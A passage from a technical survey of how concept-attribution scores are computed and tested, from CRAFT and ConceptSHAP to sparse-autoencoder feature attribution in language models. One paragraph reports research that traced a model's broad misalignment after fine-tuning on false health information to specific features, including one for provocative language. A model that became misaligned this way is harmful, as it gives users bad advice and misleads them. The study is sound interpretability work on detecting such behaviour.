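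Insertion sets every concept value to zero, then restores the value of concept $i$ alone and records how much the logit rises. Occlusion, the removal rule from earlier sections, starts with all concepts at their original values, then sets concept $i$ alone to zero and records how much the logit falls. Gradient-times-input multiplies the value of concept $i$ by the derivative of the logit with respect to that value.

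$$\begin{aligned}
\text{insertion:}\quad & \gamma(0,\dots,u_i,\dots,0) - \gamma(0)\\
\text{occlusion:}\quad & \gamma(u) - \gamma(u_1,\dots,0,\dots,u_k)\\
\text{gradient-times-input:}\quad & u_i\,\frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial u_i}(u)
\end{aligned}$$

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value work as before, with the concept values as inputs and zero as the baseline. All five rules score a single prediction, and they can disagree completely. One example is the decoded head $\gamma(a,b) = \min(a+b, 1)$ at $a = b = 1$, where the output is 1 and either concept alone would produce it.

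| Rule | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Insertion credits each concept with the whole output, because each can produce it alone. Occlusion gives neither any credit, because removing one leaves the other to produce the whole output. Gradient-times-input also gives zero, since the output is flat around this point. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline, where the output rises until both values reach 1/2 and then stays flat, so the average gradient is 1/2. The Shapley value gives each concept 1/2, because it averages over both orders of adding them, and whichever concept comes first adds 1 while the other adds nothing.

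Insertion measures whether a concept is enough by itself, and occlusion measures whether the output depends on it when everything else is present. For a head that needs both concepts, such as $\min(a,b)$ at the same point, the two rules swap results, with insertion scoring both concepts 0 and occlusion scoring both 1. The Shapley value is 1/2 for each concept under both heads. It divides the output fairly but can't distinguish "either is enough" from "both are needed", whereas comparing insertion with occlusion can.

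### Sobol indices: shares of the variance

CRAFT ranks concepts by their total Sobol index, which comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how variation in a function's inputs produces variation in its output. Despite the field's name, a Sobol index is not a sensitivity score in the sense of TCAV, whose derivative describes one tiny step. The Sobol calculation varies every concept over the whole range from zero to its actual value.

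The method multiplies each concept value by its own random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, computes the output $Y$, and repeats this many times. The total index of concept $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the random numbers except $M_i$. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when every other concept is held fixed and only concept $i$ varies.

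For $\min(a+b,1)$ at $a=b=1$, the total variance is 1/18 and the remaining variance is 1/30, so each concept has an index of 0.6 and the two indices sum to 1.2. Each concept accounts for 40% of the variance by itself. The other 20% comes from their interaction, which the total index counts once for each concept. The scores are therefore not shares of the output, and in general they don't add up to 1.

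A Sobol index also has no sign. When the head only adds up contributions, a concept's index is its squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. Contributions of 6 and −2 therefore give indices of 0.9 and 0.1. These indices don't show that the second concept lowered the logit, and they make its effect look one-ninth as large as the first concept's when it is one-third as large.

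Fel and colleagues chose the Sobol index for CRAFT because neural network gradients are noisy, and noisier in layers further from the output. They tested it on 100,000 ImageNet images by adding or removing concepts in order of importance. The logit of a ResNet50 changed faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking, whether the concepts came from NMF, PCA or two other factorisations. The test sets concept values to zero, much as the random numbers do, so it suits the Sobol index better than it suits a derivative. It also doesn't show whether Sobol indices beat occlusion or integrated gradients, which are simpler.

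CRAFT computes the index over a set of images and reports one ranking per class. The unifying framework also applies the same formula to single images.

In a separate experiment, Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT as a whole helps people predict a classifier's outputs. Participants studied images with the classifier's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its outputs for new images without an explanation. The score is the participants' accuracy divided by that of people who had studied the images without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanation helped.

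| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, class-wide concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, with concept maps for each image | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |

For huskies and wolves, where the classifier had a bias for participants to discover, CRAFT did better than all six heatmap methods tested. For the foxes, none of the methods clearly helped. These results can't separate the effect of the Sobol ranking from the effect of the concepts themselves, since ACE differs from CRAFT in both.

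### ConceptSHAP: dividing up accuracy

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) addresses the problem that a list of concepts with high TCAV scores may still leave out what matters most. It measures how much of a classifier's accuracy remains when the concepts are the only information available.

The method splits each input into parts, such as patches of an image, and records how closely each part's activations match each concept vector, setting weak matches to zero. A small network then learns to turn these values back into activations, and the classifier's own prediction head, which stays unchanged, predicts the label. The completeness score of a set of concepts $S$ is

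$$\eta(S) = \frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts in } S - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the classifier} - \text{chance}}.$$

For a two-class model with 90% accuracy, a completeness of 0.97 means that the concepts alone give an accuracy of about 89%.

A concept's ConceptSHAP score is its Shapley value with $\eta(S)$ as the payoff. A concept scores highly if adding it to other concepts recovers a lot of accuracy. This accuracy can't be computed for a single image, so ConceptSHAP always describes a dataset or a class. For this reason, *LIBERTy*, which applies ConceptSHAP to language models with concept vectors from TCAV, evaluates it only as a global explanation.

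The Shapley formula matters when concepts are informative only in combination. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent concepts is present, and each concept appears in half the inputs. Knowing only one of the concepts gives no better accuracy than guessing, so each has a completeness of 0 on its own. Together they have a completeness of 1, and ConceptSHAP gives each concept 1/2. Yeh and colleagues use a version of this example with many concepts to argue that TCAV, which relies on a first-order approximation, may miss such concepts.

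One experiment used four learned concepts, with a joint completeness of 0.97, to explain a classifier of film reviews. Of the two mostly negative concepts, one covered direct criticism, with words such as "awful" and "waste", and scored 0.280. The other covered milder negativity, with words such as "not" and "too", and scored 0.306. The two mostly positive concepts scored 0.174 and 0.141. In theory, the four scores should add up to 0.97, but they add up to 0.90. Either the published values are approximate or the calculation gave the empty set of concepts a completeness above zero.

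The researchers then appended five typical phrases of a concept to every test review. The average prediction, where lower means more negative, fell from 0.516 to 0.103 with phrases of direct criticism, but only to 0.364 with the milder ones. The milder concept had the smaller effect on the output even though its ConceptSHAP score was higher. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps to detect weakly negative reviews, which could not be detected from direct criticism. This is plausible, and it illustrates how ConceptSHAP differs from the other rules, since it scores a concept by how much it helps make correct predictions recoverable rather than by how much it changes the output.

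A per-class version measures the accuracy only on inputs of one class. For a classifier of 50 animal species, the method learned 70 concepts and kept 53 after deleting near-duplicates. One of them, grass, was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

High completeness doesn't show that a classifier uses the concepts. The small network can learn to extract whatever information the concept values contain, and Yeh and colleagues note in a later review that even a random direction in the activations carries some information about the prediction. A large enough set of meaningless directions could therefore score well, so the original method also rewards concepts whose closest examples resemble one another and penalises concepts that overlap.

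### When the scores add up exactly

Completeness has another meaning in this literature. ConceptSHAP divides model completeness among the concepts, and model completeness measures how well the concept values can reproduce what the model does. Attribution completeness requires the scores for a prediction, plus a baseline value, to sum to the output. A dictionary can have either kind of completeness without the other.

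Attribution completeness is guaranteed for the simple rules when the decoded head is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the concept values plus a constant:

$$\gamma(u) = b + a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2 + \dots + a_k u_k .$$

Insertion adds $a_i u_i$ to the constant $b$, and occlusion subtracts it from the total, so both give part $i$ a score of $a_i u_i$. Gradient-times-input gives the same score because the derivative with respect to $u_i$ is $a_i$. The scores plus $b$ sum to the output.

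The zebra photograph from the hand-worked factorisation had a value of 2 for stripes, with direction $(2,1,0)$, and 1 for grass, with direction $(0,1,3)$. Let the zebra logit be the sum of the first two channels minus the third, plus 1. Each unit of stripes then adds $2+1-0 = 3$ to the logit, and each unit of grass adds $0+1-3 = -2$. Stripes contribute 6 and grass −2, so with the constant of 1 the logit is 5. Inserting stripes alone raises the logit from 1 to 7, and removing them from the full set lowers it from 5 to −1, a change of 6 both times.

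The decoded head is affine whenever the decoder and the prediction head are affine, however complicated the encoder is. Most dictionaries, including NMF, PCA and SAEs, meet this condition when fitted to the last layer. ICE fits its dictionary one step earlier, to the last grid of activations, but its decoded head is still affine because the network only averages the grid positions before its final weighted sum. ICE multiplies a concept's average strength over the grid by the concept's weight for the class, which is exactly $a_i u_i$.

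The guarantee applies to logits and generally fails for probabilities, because the conversion from logits to probabilities is nonlinear. It also fails for earlier layers followed by nonlinear steps. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value are complete in those cases too, as in the $\min(a+b,1)$ example, but they require more computation.

### How far the scores can miss the original output

A complete set of scores adds up to $\gamma(u)$, which differs from the original output by the fidelity error. Kůr and colleagues prove bounds on this error and several related ones. They measure every error as a root mean square, the square root of the average squared difference over a set of images.

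The reconstruction error is the gap between the original and the rebuilt activations. The model completeness error is the smallest error that any function of the concept values could achieve in predicting the original output, whether or not that function uses the decoder. Unlike the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues, which counts correct labels, it compares outputs with outputs, so it also penalises concepts that fail to reproduce the classifier's mistakes. The three errors are related by

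$$\text{model completeness error} \;\le\; \text{fidelity error} \;\le\; L \times \text{reconstruction error}.$$

The left inequality holds because the decoded head is a function of the concept values, so the best such function can't do worse. In the right inequality, $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the prediction head, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in the activations. The zebra head has weights $(1,1,-1)$, whose length is $\sqrt{3}$, so $L$ is about 1.73. If a dictionary rebuilds $(4,3,3)$ as $(4,3,2.9)$, the reconstruction error for that image is 0.1. The bound limits the change in the logit to 0.173, and the logit changes by 0.1.

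A similar inequality covers the scores:

$$\text{attribution error} \;\le\; \text{fidelity error} + \text{additivity error}.$$

The attribution error is the gap between the original output and the sum of the scores plus the baseline. The additivity error is the gap between that sum and the output for the rebuilt activations. In the $\min(a+b,1)$ example, insertion overshoots the output by 1, and occlusion and gradient-times-input undershoot it by 1, so all three have an additivity error of 1. With an affine decoded head, the additivity error is zero and the attribution error equals the fidelity error. The same is true of integrated gradients and the Shapley value with any head they can be applied to, because their scores sum to $\gamma(u) - \gamma(0)$.

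For curved heads, Kůr and colleagues prove that the additivity error of the three simple rules is at most

$$M \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|u\|^4},$$

where $M$ limits how quickly the gradient of the decoded head can change and $\|u\|$ is the length of the list of concept values. The more nearly straight the head, the smaller $M$ and the closer the scores come to adding up. The theorem needs a finite $M$, which rules out functions with sharp corners. Neither $\min(a+b,1)$ nor an ordinary stack of layers that replace negative numbers with zero satisfies this condition across its corners. The result is therefore of limited use for the early layers of many image classifiers, where a guarantee would be most welcome.

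### The bounds on ResNet-50

Kůr and colleagues tested the bounds on a ResNet-50 with five kinds of dictionary: PCA, NMF, k-means, an SAE, and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder. Each had 5, 25 or 50 concepts. For each of three random seeds, they drew 25,000 ImageNet photographs, fitted the dictionaries to half of them and measured the errors on the rest. They ran the tests at the last grid of activations and at the layer just before the final weighted sum.

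The fidelity error was about a quarter of its upper limit at the later layer and about a tenth at the grid, with little difference between dictionaries. The limit assumes that every reconstruction error points in the direction the head magnifies most. The actual errors pointed in many directions, and the head magnified them about 26% as much as the limit assumes. At the grid, the network also averages over 49 positions, which partly cancelled the errors.

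A bound four to ten times too high is still valid, but an analyst rarely needs it, because they can measure the fidelity error directly by running the prediction head on the rebuilt activations. In practice, the bound is useful because it justifies training a dictionary to minimise reconstruction error, since doing so lowers the bound on the other errors.

To estimate the model completeness error, the researchers trained other functions to predict the original outputs from the concept values. The best function reduced the error by at most about 9% compared with the decoded head. Most of the remaining error therefore seems to come from information missing from the concept values rather than from a poor decoder, although a better function might still exist. They found no improvement with k-means at the later layer, where each image belongs almost entirely to one cluster and the decoded head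 already gives every cluster its average output.

With the four affine decoders, the additivity error was below 0.00002, which is rounding error. But the fidelity error was about 6, meaning that the scores added up to a number that typically missed the predicted class's real logit by that much. Changing one logit by 6 while the others stay fixed multiplies or divides the odds of that class by about 400. These dictionaries had at most 50 concepts for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a dictionary for a single class should do better. Still, the result shows why a claim that concept scores "sum to the prediction" should be reported with a fidelity error.

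With the nonlinear decoder, the three rules produced different scores. With 50 concepts, the additivity error reached 3.5 for insertion and 4.5 for occlusion, while for gradient-times-input it never exceeded 0.25. Gradient-times-input scores add up well when a network is piecewise linear and each piece would nearly pass through the origin if extended, which is probably the case here. They failed to add up in the $\min(a+b,1)$ example because the function is constant at 1 on the relevant piece.

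The theoretical limit on the attribution error for this decoder was between about 1,700 and 2,700, hundreds of times the actual error. Even this limit is doubtful, because Kůr and colleagues estimated $M$ from pairs of nearby points, which doesn't guarantee that the limit holds. The decoder contains a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero, so its gradient jumps, and strictly no finite $M$ exists if the concept values cross such a jump.

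Adding concepts also didn't reliably improve the scores. As the nonlinear dictionary grew, the fidelity error fell, but the attribution error for insertion stayed almost the same because the additivity error grew. For occlusion, the fidelity and additivity errors partly cancelled, and the attribution error fell below the fidelity error. An analyst who checks only the sum might wrongly conclude that the scores are accurate.

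### Optimal rankings at the last layer

Besides adding up correctly, the scores must rank the concepts correctly. Fel and colleagues proved that the gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE rules all produce the best possible ranking at the last layer. RISE scores a concept by the average output over many random masks that leave the concept fully present.

"Best possible" here means best on three tests. Two are the insertion and deletion tests from the previous section, applied to concept values instead of image segments. The third, μFidelity, removes random groups of concepts and measures the correlation between each group's total score and the resulting fall in the logit.

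The proof relies on the head being affine, which means that removing a concept lowers the logit by its contribution $a_i u_i$, whichever other concepts are present. The largest drop from removing a given number of concepts therefore comes from removing those with the largest contributions, so sorting by contribution is optimal at every step. For μFidelity, the drop in the logit equals the sum of the removed contributions, so the correlation is 1. Gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and occlusion all equal the contribution, while RISE equals half the contribution plus an amount that is the same for every concept.

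(The paper's appendix gives integrated gradients as half the contribution. This looks like a slip, since averaging a constant gradient leaves it unchanged. The ranking is the same either way, but with the factor of one half the scores would no longer add up.)

Several other rules fail the condition. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, reduce to the weight $a_i$, which doesn't depend on the concept's value. They can therefore rank an absent concept first, as with the stripes missing from the picture of grass. VarGrad, which uses the variance of those noisy gradients, scores every concept zero because the gradient of an affine head is constant. The Sobol index fails when contributions have mixed signs. For contributions of 6, 1 and −2, it ranks the last concept second, even though removing that concept would raise the logit.

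The theorem implies that the choice among the four rules doesn't matter at the last layer, so an analyst can use whichever takes the least compute. But the tests remove concepts from the rebuilt activations and use the same zero baseline as the scores, so a ranking can be optimal on them even when the dictionary rebuilds the activations badly or mixes several concepts in one direction.

Fel and colleagues also compared layers of a ResNet50, from an early block to the last. Dictionary quality and the results of the three tests tended to be best at the end of the network. They recommend NMF at the last layer, with integrated gradients as the score. This seems to conflict with CRAFT, which goes back to earlier layers on the grounds that the last one blends distinct concepts. The measurements covered reconstruction, stability and similar properties, but did not test whether people can tell the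 concepts apart.

Scores for single images can still be combined to summarize a class. Fel and colleagues find the top-scoring concept in each image, then report each concept's prevalence, which is based on how often it ranks first, and its reliability, which is the classifier's accuracy on the images where it does. For the class "lemon", the concept of a pile of round, yellow objects had a reliability of only 40%. A class-wide average of contributions would not have shown this, because a concept can strongly raise the lemon logit both in images of lemons and in images of other things.

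### Why one class and not another

A concept can contribute a lot to one logit without affecting the prediction. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a concept that adds 3 to the logit of every class changes no probability. Yet at the last layer, insertion, occlusion, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and the Shapley value would all give that concept a score of 3 for every class.

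Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, instead score concepts by their contribution to the difference between two logits. The analyst picks a target class and an alternative, called the foil, and asks why the classifier ranked one above the other. The method fits an NMF dictionary to the target class and applies integrated gradients to the margin, the target's logit minus the foil's. A concept's score is positive if it moved the margin towards the target and negative if it moved it towards the foil.

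At the last layer, a concept's contrastive score is its contribution to the target logit minus its contribution to the foil logit. If a concept adds 5 to the target "beagle" and 6 to the foil "English foxhound", its score is −1, although an ordinary explanation of "beagle" would list it as strong support. Visser and colleagues report both contributions as well as the difference. The separate contributions are needed to tell whether a score near zero comes from a concept that matters to neither class or from one that matters equally to both.

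They illustrate the method with a ResNet50 that often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. Of the ten beagle concepts, one that was important for "beagle" in general mattered much less for distinguishing this pair, while another strongly favoured the foxhound. Several raised both logits, and these effects largely cancelled out. When the foil was a Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often, more concepts clearly favoured the beagle. The network may therefore confuse beagles with foxhounds because these concepts provide little evidence to separate them.

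To check the rankings, the researchers removed the top two concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. The margin moved in the predicted direction more than after removing random concepts. The contrastive ranking also did better than a class-wide ranking by Sobol index, especially for concepts that favour the foil. But Sobol indices have no sign, so that ranking couldn't have predicted a direction. A comparison with signed contributions to the target logit alone would show more clearly what the contrast adds.

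Another test compared the change in the margin with the change in a broader contrast, such as all dogs against everything else. Removing the top concepts for beagle against foxhound also changed the dog contrast considerably, so these concepts carry a lot of general evidence for "dog". For less similar foils, removing the top concepts changed the margin more than the broader contrast. The pattern was similar for the other target classes, 12 in all.

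Visser and colleagues advise caution about the size of the scores, because NMF loses information when it rebuilds the activations. The problem may be worse for a margin than for a single logit, because similar classes often have similar logits. A fidelity error that barely affects the explanation of "beagle" could exceed the difference between beagle and foxhound, unless the errors in the two logits cancel. In the 202-pair test, they therefore removed concepts from the original activations by subtracting the part along the concepts' directions, and the ranking held up there too.

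Fitting the dictionary only to the target class can also leave out relevant features. If foxhounds have a feature that the beagle images lack, the ten concepts may not represent it, so the explanation can't show that its absence favored the beagle class. Adding the feature to the dictionary wouldn't help, given the zero baseline. As a next step, Visser and colleagues propose shared dictionaries, such as those from sparse autoencoders, which would at least let an analyst compare all classes on the same concepts.

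## Scoring learned features in language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one list of activations for each token position. Each layer updates these lists, and the model uses the list at the last position to compute a logit for every possible next token. Researchers often look for concepts in these activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each list as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. If the SAE is applied to a middle layer, the later layers form the prediction head, so the effect of removing a feature is rarely a simple weighted sum.

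### Activation times gradient

At token position $t$, the SAE splits the activations into

$$x_t = \sum_i f_{i,t}\,v_i + b + \varepsilon_t .$$

Here $f_{i,t}$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_t$ is the reconstruction error, the part that the SAE misses. Let $m$ be the output to explain, such as the log-probability of a particular next token. The attribution of feature $i$ is

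$$A_i = \sum_t f_{i,t}\,\big(v_i \cdot \nabla_{x_t} m\big).$$

The attribution $A_i$ is gradient-times-input with the features as inputs. Removing the feature subtracts $f_{i,t}\,v_i$ from the activations at each position, so $m$ would change by $-A_i$ if the gradient stayed constant during the removal.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) applied this estimate to SAE features after other researchers had used it for other parts of a network. The estimate is faster than actually removing features, because one backward pass through the model gives the gradient at every position, which is enough to score every feature, while removal takes a separate run for each. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) typically uses an SAE with two million features, far too many to remove one by one.

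The formula above uses zero as the baseline. Marks and colleagues also compare pairs of prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and ask what makes the model prefer "is" to "are". The baseline is then the feature's activation on the other prompt, so a feature that is equally active on both scores zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the feature's average activation over a large set of prompts.

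Suppose a feature is scored by its attribution to the log-probability of "Turkish" after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The feature has an activation of 4 at "Turkey" and 2 at "people", and the gradient of the log-probability along its direction is −0.03 at "Turkey" and −0.01 at "people". Its attribution is $4 \times (-0.03) + 2 \times (-0.01) = -0.14$. Removing the feature should raise the log-probability by about 0.14, which multiplies the probability by $e^{0.14}$, or 1.15.

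Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, removed learned features on a prompt where Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing one feature raised the probability to 0.403, a factor of about 1.15, which was close to the gradient's prediction. Another feature ranked first in a statistical test of which features vary with the model's answers across prompts. Removing that feature changed the activations four times as much but raised the probability only to 0.353, again close to the gradient's prediction. Guo and colleagues chose the example to illustrate this contrast, so it doesn't show how often such contrasts occur.

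### How close the estimate comes to removal

Guo and colleagues also compared estimates with actual removals in four models, on tasks such as naming capitals and doing simple arithmetic. The first row of the table covers only removals that had some effect.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates with the correct sign | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correlation between estimate and effect | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

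The estimate usually matched the direction of the effect in every model, but it predicted the size much less accurately in the two Gemma models. All the features had passed the statistical test mentioned above, so they were not a random sample.

The estimate gets worse as the change in the activations grows. When Guo and colleagues moved the activations at the last position slightly along a feature's direction, the estimate was almost exact. When they moved them by as much as the feature's highest activation on the test prompts, the result differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size in 4% to 24% of cases, depending on the model. At five times that distance, this happened in 65% to 74% of cases. Removing a feature changes it by no more than its own activation, so removal usually stays within the more reliable range, although it can change many positions at once.

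Integrated gradients can help when the gradient changes between the baseline and the actual value. Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate was accurate for most features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, but too low in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients with ten points. This takes more compute, and the extra compute grows with the model's depth because features that depend on one another need separate calculations. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend integrated gradients, or a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, when the output is saturated.

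With a large SAE, it takes less compute to shortlist features with the simple estimate and then test only those. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did this for a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on false health information. They collected 35 pairs of completions, each with one aligned and one misaligned response to the same prompt. They scored each feature by how much more it contributed to the misaligned completion and kept the top 100. They then suppressed these features in the misaligned model and strengthened them in an aligned one.

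More of these features changed the behaviour than did the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models. Strengthening the top-scoring feature, which responds to provocative language, increased misalignment by 53%. Suppressing a feature is a closer check on attribution than strengthening it in another model, which tests whether the feature can cause the behaviour and is therefore nearer to a test of sensitivity than of contribution.

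### Effects on features in later layers

Researchers also use attribution to build graphs of how features in one layer affect features in the next. Each link in an attribution graph is a first-order estimate of one feature's effect on another. The SAE, rather than the language model, can make these estimates fail. A TopK SAE keeps only the highest-scoring features, for example 16 out of 32,768, so a small change can push a feature past the cutoff and make its activation jump from zero to a substantial value. The gradient doesn't capture this jump because it is computed with the set of active features held fixed.

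Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, across five pairs of public SAEs for small Pythia models. For one pair, the standard graph had a median error of 0.739, where 0 is exact and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Li's correction adds the predicted change to every feature's score, including those of inactive features, and then selects the top 16 again. This lowered the error to 0.121.

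Removing many features at once requires integrated gradients. When Li removed all 16 active features, the error was 0.631 with the standard graph and 0.670 with the corrected one. Using integrated gradients and then making a new selection kept the error to at most 0.124.

The corrected graph predicted the next layer's features better than the standard graph did, but it predicted the model's output worse. Li wrote the predicted activations back into the model and used them to predict changes in its preference between two verb forms. The average error was 0.285 logits with the corrected graph, 0.146 with the standard one, and 0.237 when predicting no change. When one feature replaces another at the cutoff, the SAE's reconstruction changes more than the model's activations do. The reconstruction error normally cancels this excess, but Li's test held that error fixed. Much of the switching between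 features therefore seems to come from the SAE's selection rule rather than the language model.

### What the reconstruction error leaves unexplained

The public SAEs in Li's study left 6% to 22% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and those of Marks and colleagues left 1% to 15%. As with image dictionaries, the missing share of the model's output may be larger or smaller than the unexplained share of the variance.

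Marks and colleagues therefore treat the reconstruction error as an extra component with its own attribution, $\varepsilon_t \cdot \nabla_{x_t} m$. On tasks that required matching a verb to its subject, fewer than 100 components, including error terms, recovered most of Pythia-70M's performance. But removing the error terms of the residual stream (the main list of activations that passes from layer to layer) severely disrupted the model, so its performance depended partly on terms that nobody could interpret.

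Including the error doesn't make the scores attribution-complete either, because gradient-times-input scores generally don't add up to the change in a nonlinear model's output.

Estimates can closely match the effects of removing features even when the reconstruction error is large. Guo and colleagues left the error in place whenever they removed a feature, so it could not worsen the match. The SAE for Llama-3.1-8B had the most unexplained variance of their four SAEs, 27.5%, yet its estimates matched the effects of removal best. An analyst therefore needs to report the size or attribution of the error separately.

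### LIBERTy: changing the concept in the text

Removing a feature tests a direction in the activations, which may not match the concept a person has in mind. *LIBERTy* instead changes the concept in the text and measures the effect on the model's prediction. In its three datasets, models predict a nurse's risk of workplace violence from an interview about their work, a patient's disease from a medical forum post, and a job applicant's quality from a personal statement.

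Each dataset starts with a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each concept from its causes and random noise. In the nursing data, for instance, gender and race influence the department, and all the concepts influence the risk of violence. GPT-4o then turns the concept values into text, using a template and a few facts about the fictional person.

To create a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, keep the noise, template and personal facts fixed, and recalculate everything that depends on the changed concept. GPT-4o then writes the new text with its randomness switched off. In one example, changing a nurse from male to female also moved the nurse from a psychiatric department to intensive care. The reference effect for a change is the difference between the model's predictions for the two texts.

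The researchers tested ConceptSHAP, which divides recoverable accuracy among concepts using Shapley values. ConceptSHAP usually learns its own concepts, but here the concepts were fixed in advance. For each concept, they computed a TCAV vector from texts with and without it, then gave the vector to ConceptSHAP. They ran ConceptSHAP on DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5, which they had fine-tuned for the tasks.

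ConceptSHAP gives only global scores, so the comparison ranked concepts over a whole dataset. The table shows the share of concept pairs that each method put in the same order as the reference effects, averaged over the three models. A random ranking would average 0.5.

| Method | Workplace violence | Disease | Job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned model | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
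| Counterfactuals written by another language model | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations | not tested | 0.62 | not tested |
| ConceptSHAP with TCAV vectors | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

(The published average for ConceptSHAP on job applicants is 0.448, but the three models' scores average 0.464.)

ConceptSHAP came last on all three datasets, behind the methods shown here and four other matching methods. For DeBERTa on the disease data, the most influential concepts were sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness, but ConceptSHAP's top three were dizziness, nasal congestion and weakness. The best method, matching, finds real texts that resemble the original but have the desired concept value, and compares the model's predictions for them. It measures similarity with a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on the same task.

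These results are strong evidence against using this combination to predict what happens when a concept changes. They don't show whether the vectors or the Shapley scores caused the failure. ConceptSHAP measures recoverable accuracy, not the size of such effects. The reference effect of gender also includes any effect that passes through the department, so gender could have a large effect on a model that responds only to the department. *LIBERTy* did not test attribution to SAE features, and its results don't carry over to them.

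### The case for building interpretability into training

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training, lack guarantees because standard training rewards only good predictions. Such training does not require the model to divide its activations into meaningful concepts, or to respond sensibly when someone removes one. A post-hoc method may still find such concepts, but they are not guaranteed to exist.

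Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance (agreement), and training must have prepared the model for the state that the intervention creates (validity). Gradients can fail the agreement condition, and replacing a word with an arbitrary filler can fail the validity condition.

They also object that an SAE can reconstruct activations well even if its features play no causal role, and that different random seeds produce different features. They argue that even a faithful explanation may be somewhat arbitrary because two equally accurate models can work differently inside.

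Their alternative is Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept layer just before its output. The logit for a token $y$ is exactly

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is a residual that no concept accounts for. The training text carries labels from a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Training also hides some of the tokens, so the model learns to handle missing input. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. In experiments with smaller models, the performance cost of the concept layer did not grow with scale.

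Madsen and colleagues don't claim that this makes the whole model understandable. The equation explains how the concepts produce the logits, but not how earlier layers computed the concepts. A concept's name can also leave out some of what the concept encodes, for example if the "sports" concept carries information about gender.

Defenders of post-hoc methods can reply that a method without a guarantee may still work, and that analysts can check whether it does. Analysts can measure agreement in any model whose activations they can edit, and Guo and colleagues did so. An SAE fitted just before the final weighted sum also provides exact sums without special training, once the reconstruction error is counted. Special training adds concepts with names chosen in advance and encourages the model to use them.

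If two equally accurate models work differently, their explanations should differ, because an auditor wants to know about the one in use. The dependence on random seeds is harder to dismiss, though Li found that SAEs from different seeds have more in common than a feature-by-feature comparison suggests. Matching features one to one recovered only 22% of an attribution graph, by squared size, from another seed's graph, while allowing combinations of features recovered 57%. This is evidence that the SAEs capture overlapping information, but not that any single feature is the model's own unit of computation.

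Validity is the hardest condition for post-hoc methods to meet. Removing a feature may produce activations that never occur naturally, and measuring the output accurately doesn't fix this. A baseline taken from real prompts at least keeps each feature within its normal range. Madsen and colleagues use a similar standard for their own concept edits, counting them as valid if they stay within the range of observed values. Steerling-8B's advantage is therefore clearer for missing words, which appeared throughout its training, than for edited concepts.

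## Testing whether the scores reproduce the model's output

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's internal computation. Researchers have no correct concept scores to compare against for real networks, so they usually test faithfulness through the model's outputs. A deletion test removes the highest-ranked concepts and measures how far the model's performance falls. A surrogate test measures how well the model's output can be reconstructed from the explanation. A method can pass one test and fail the other. For example, CRAFT does fairly well in deletion tests, but in one surrogate benchmark its explanations reproduced a network's logits no better than random explanations did.

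### What a deletion curve shows

*Sparks of Explainability* deletes a concept from a layer by setting the concept's value to 0. It records the network's output, then does the same for the next concept in the ranking. *FACE* summarizes the resulting accuracy curve by the area above it, so a steep fall in accuracy gives a score close to 1. For its insertion score, *FACE* starts from blank activations and measures how quickly accuracy recovers as it adds the concepts back.

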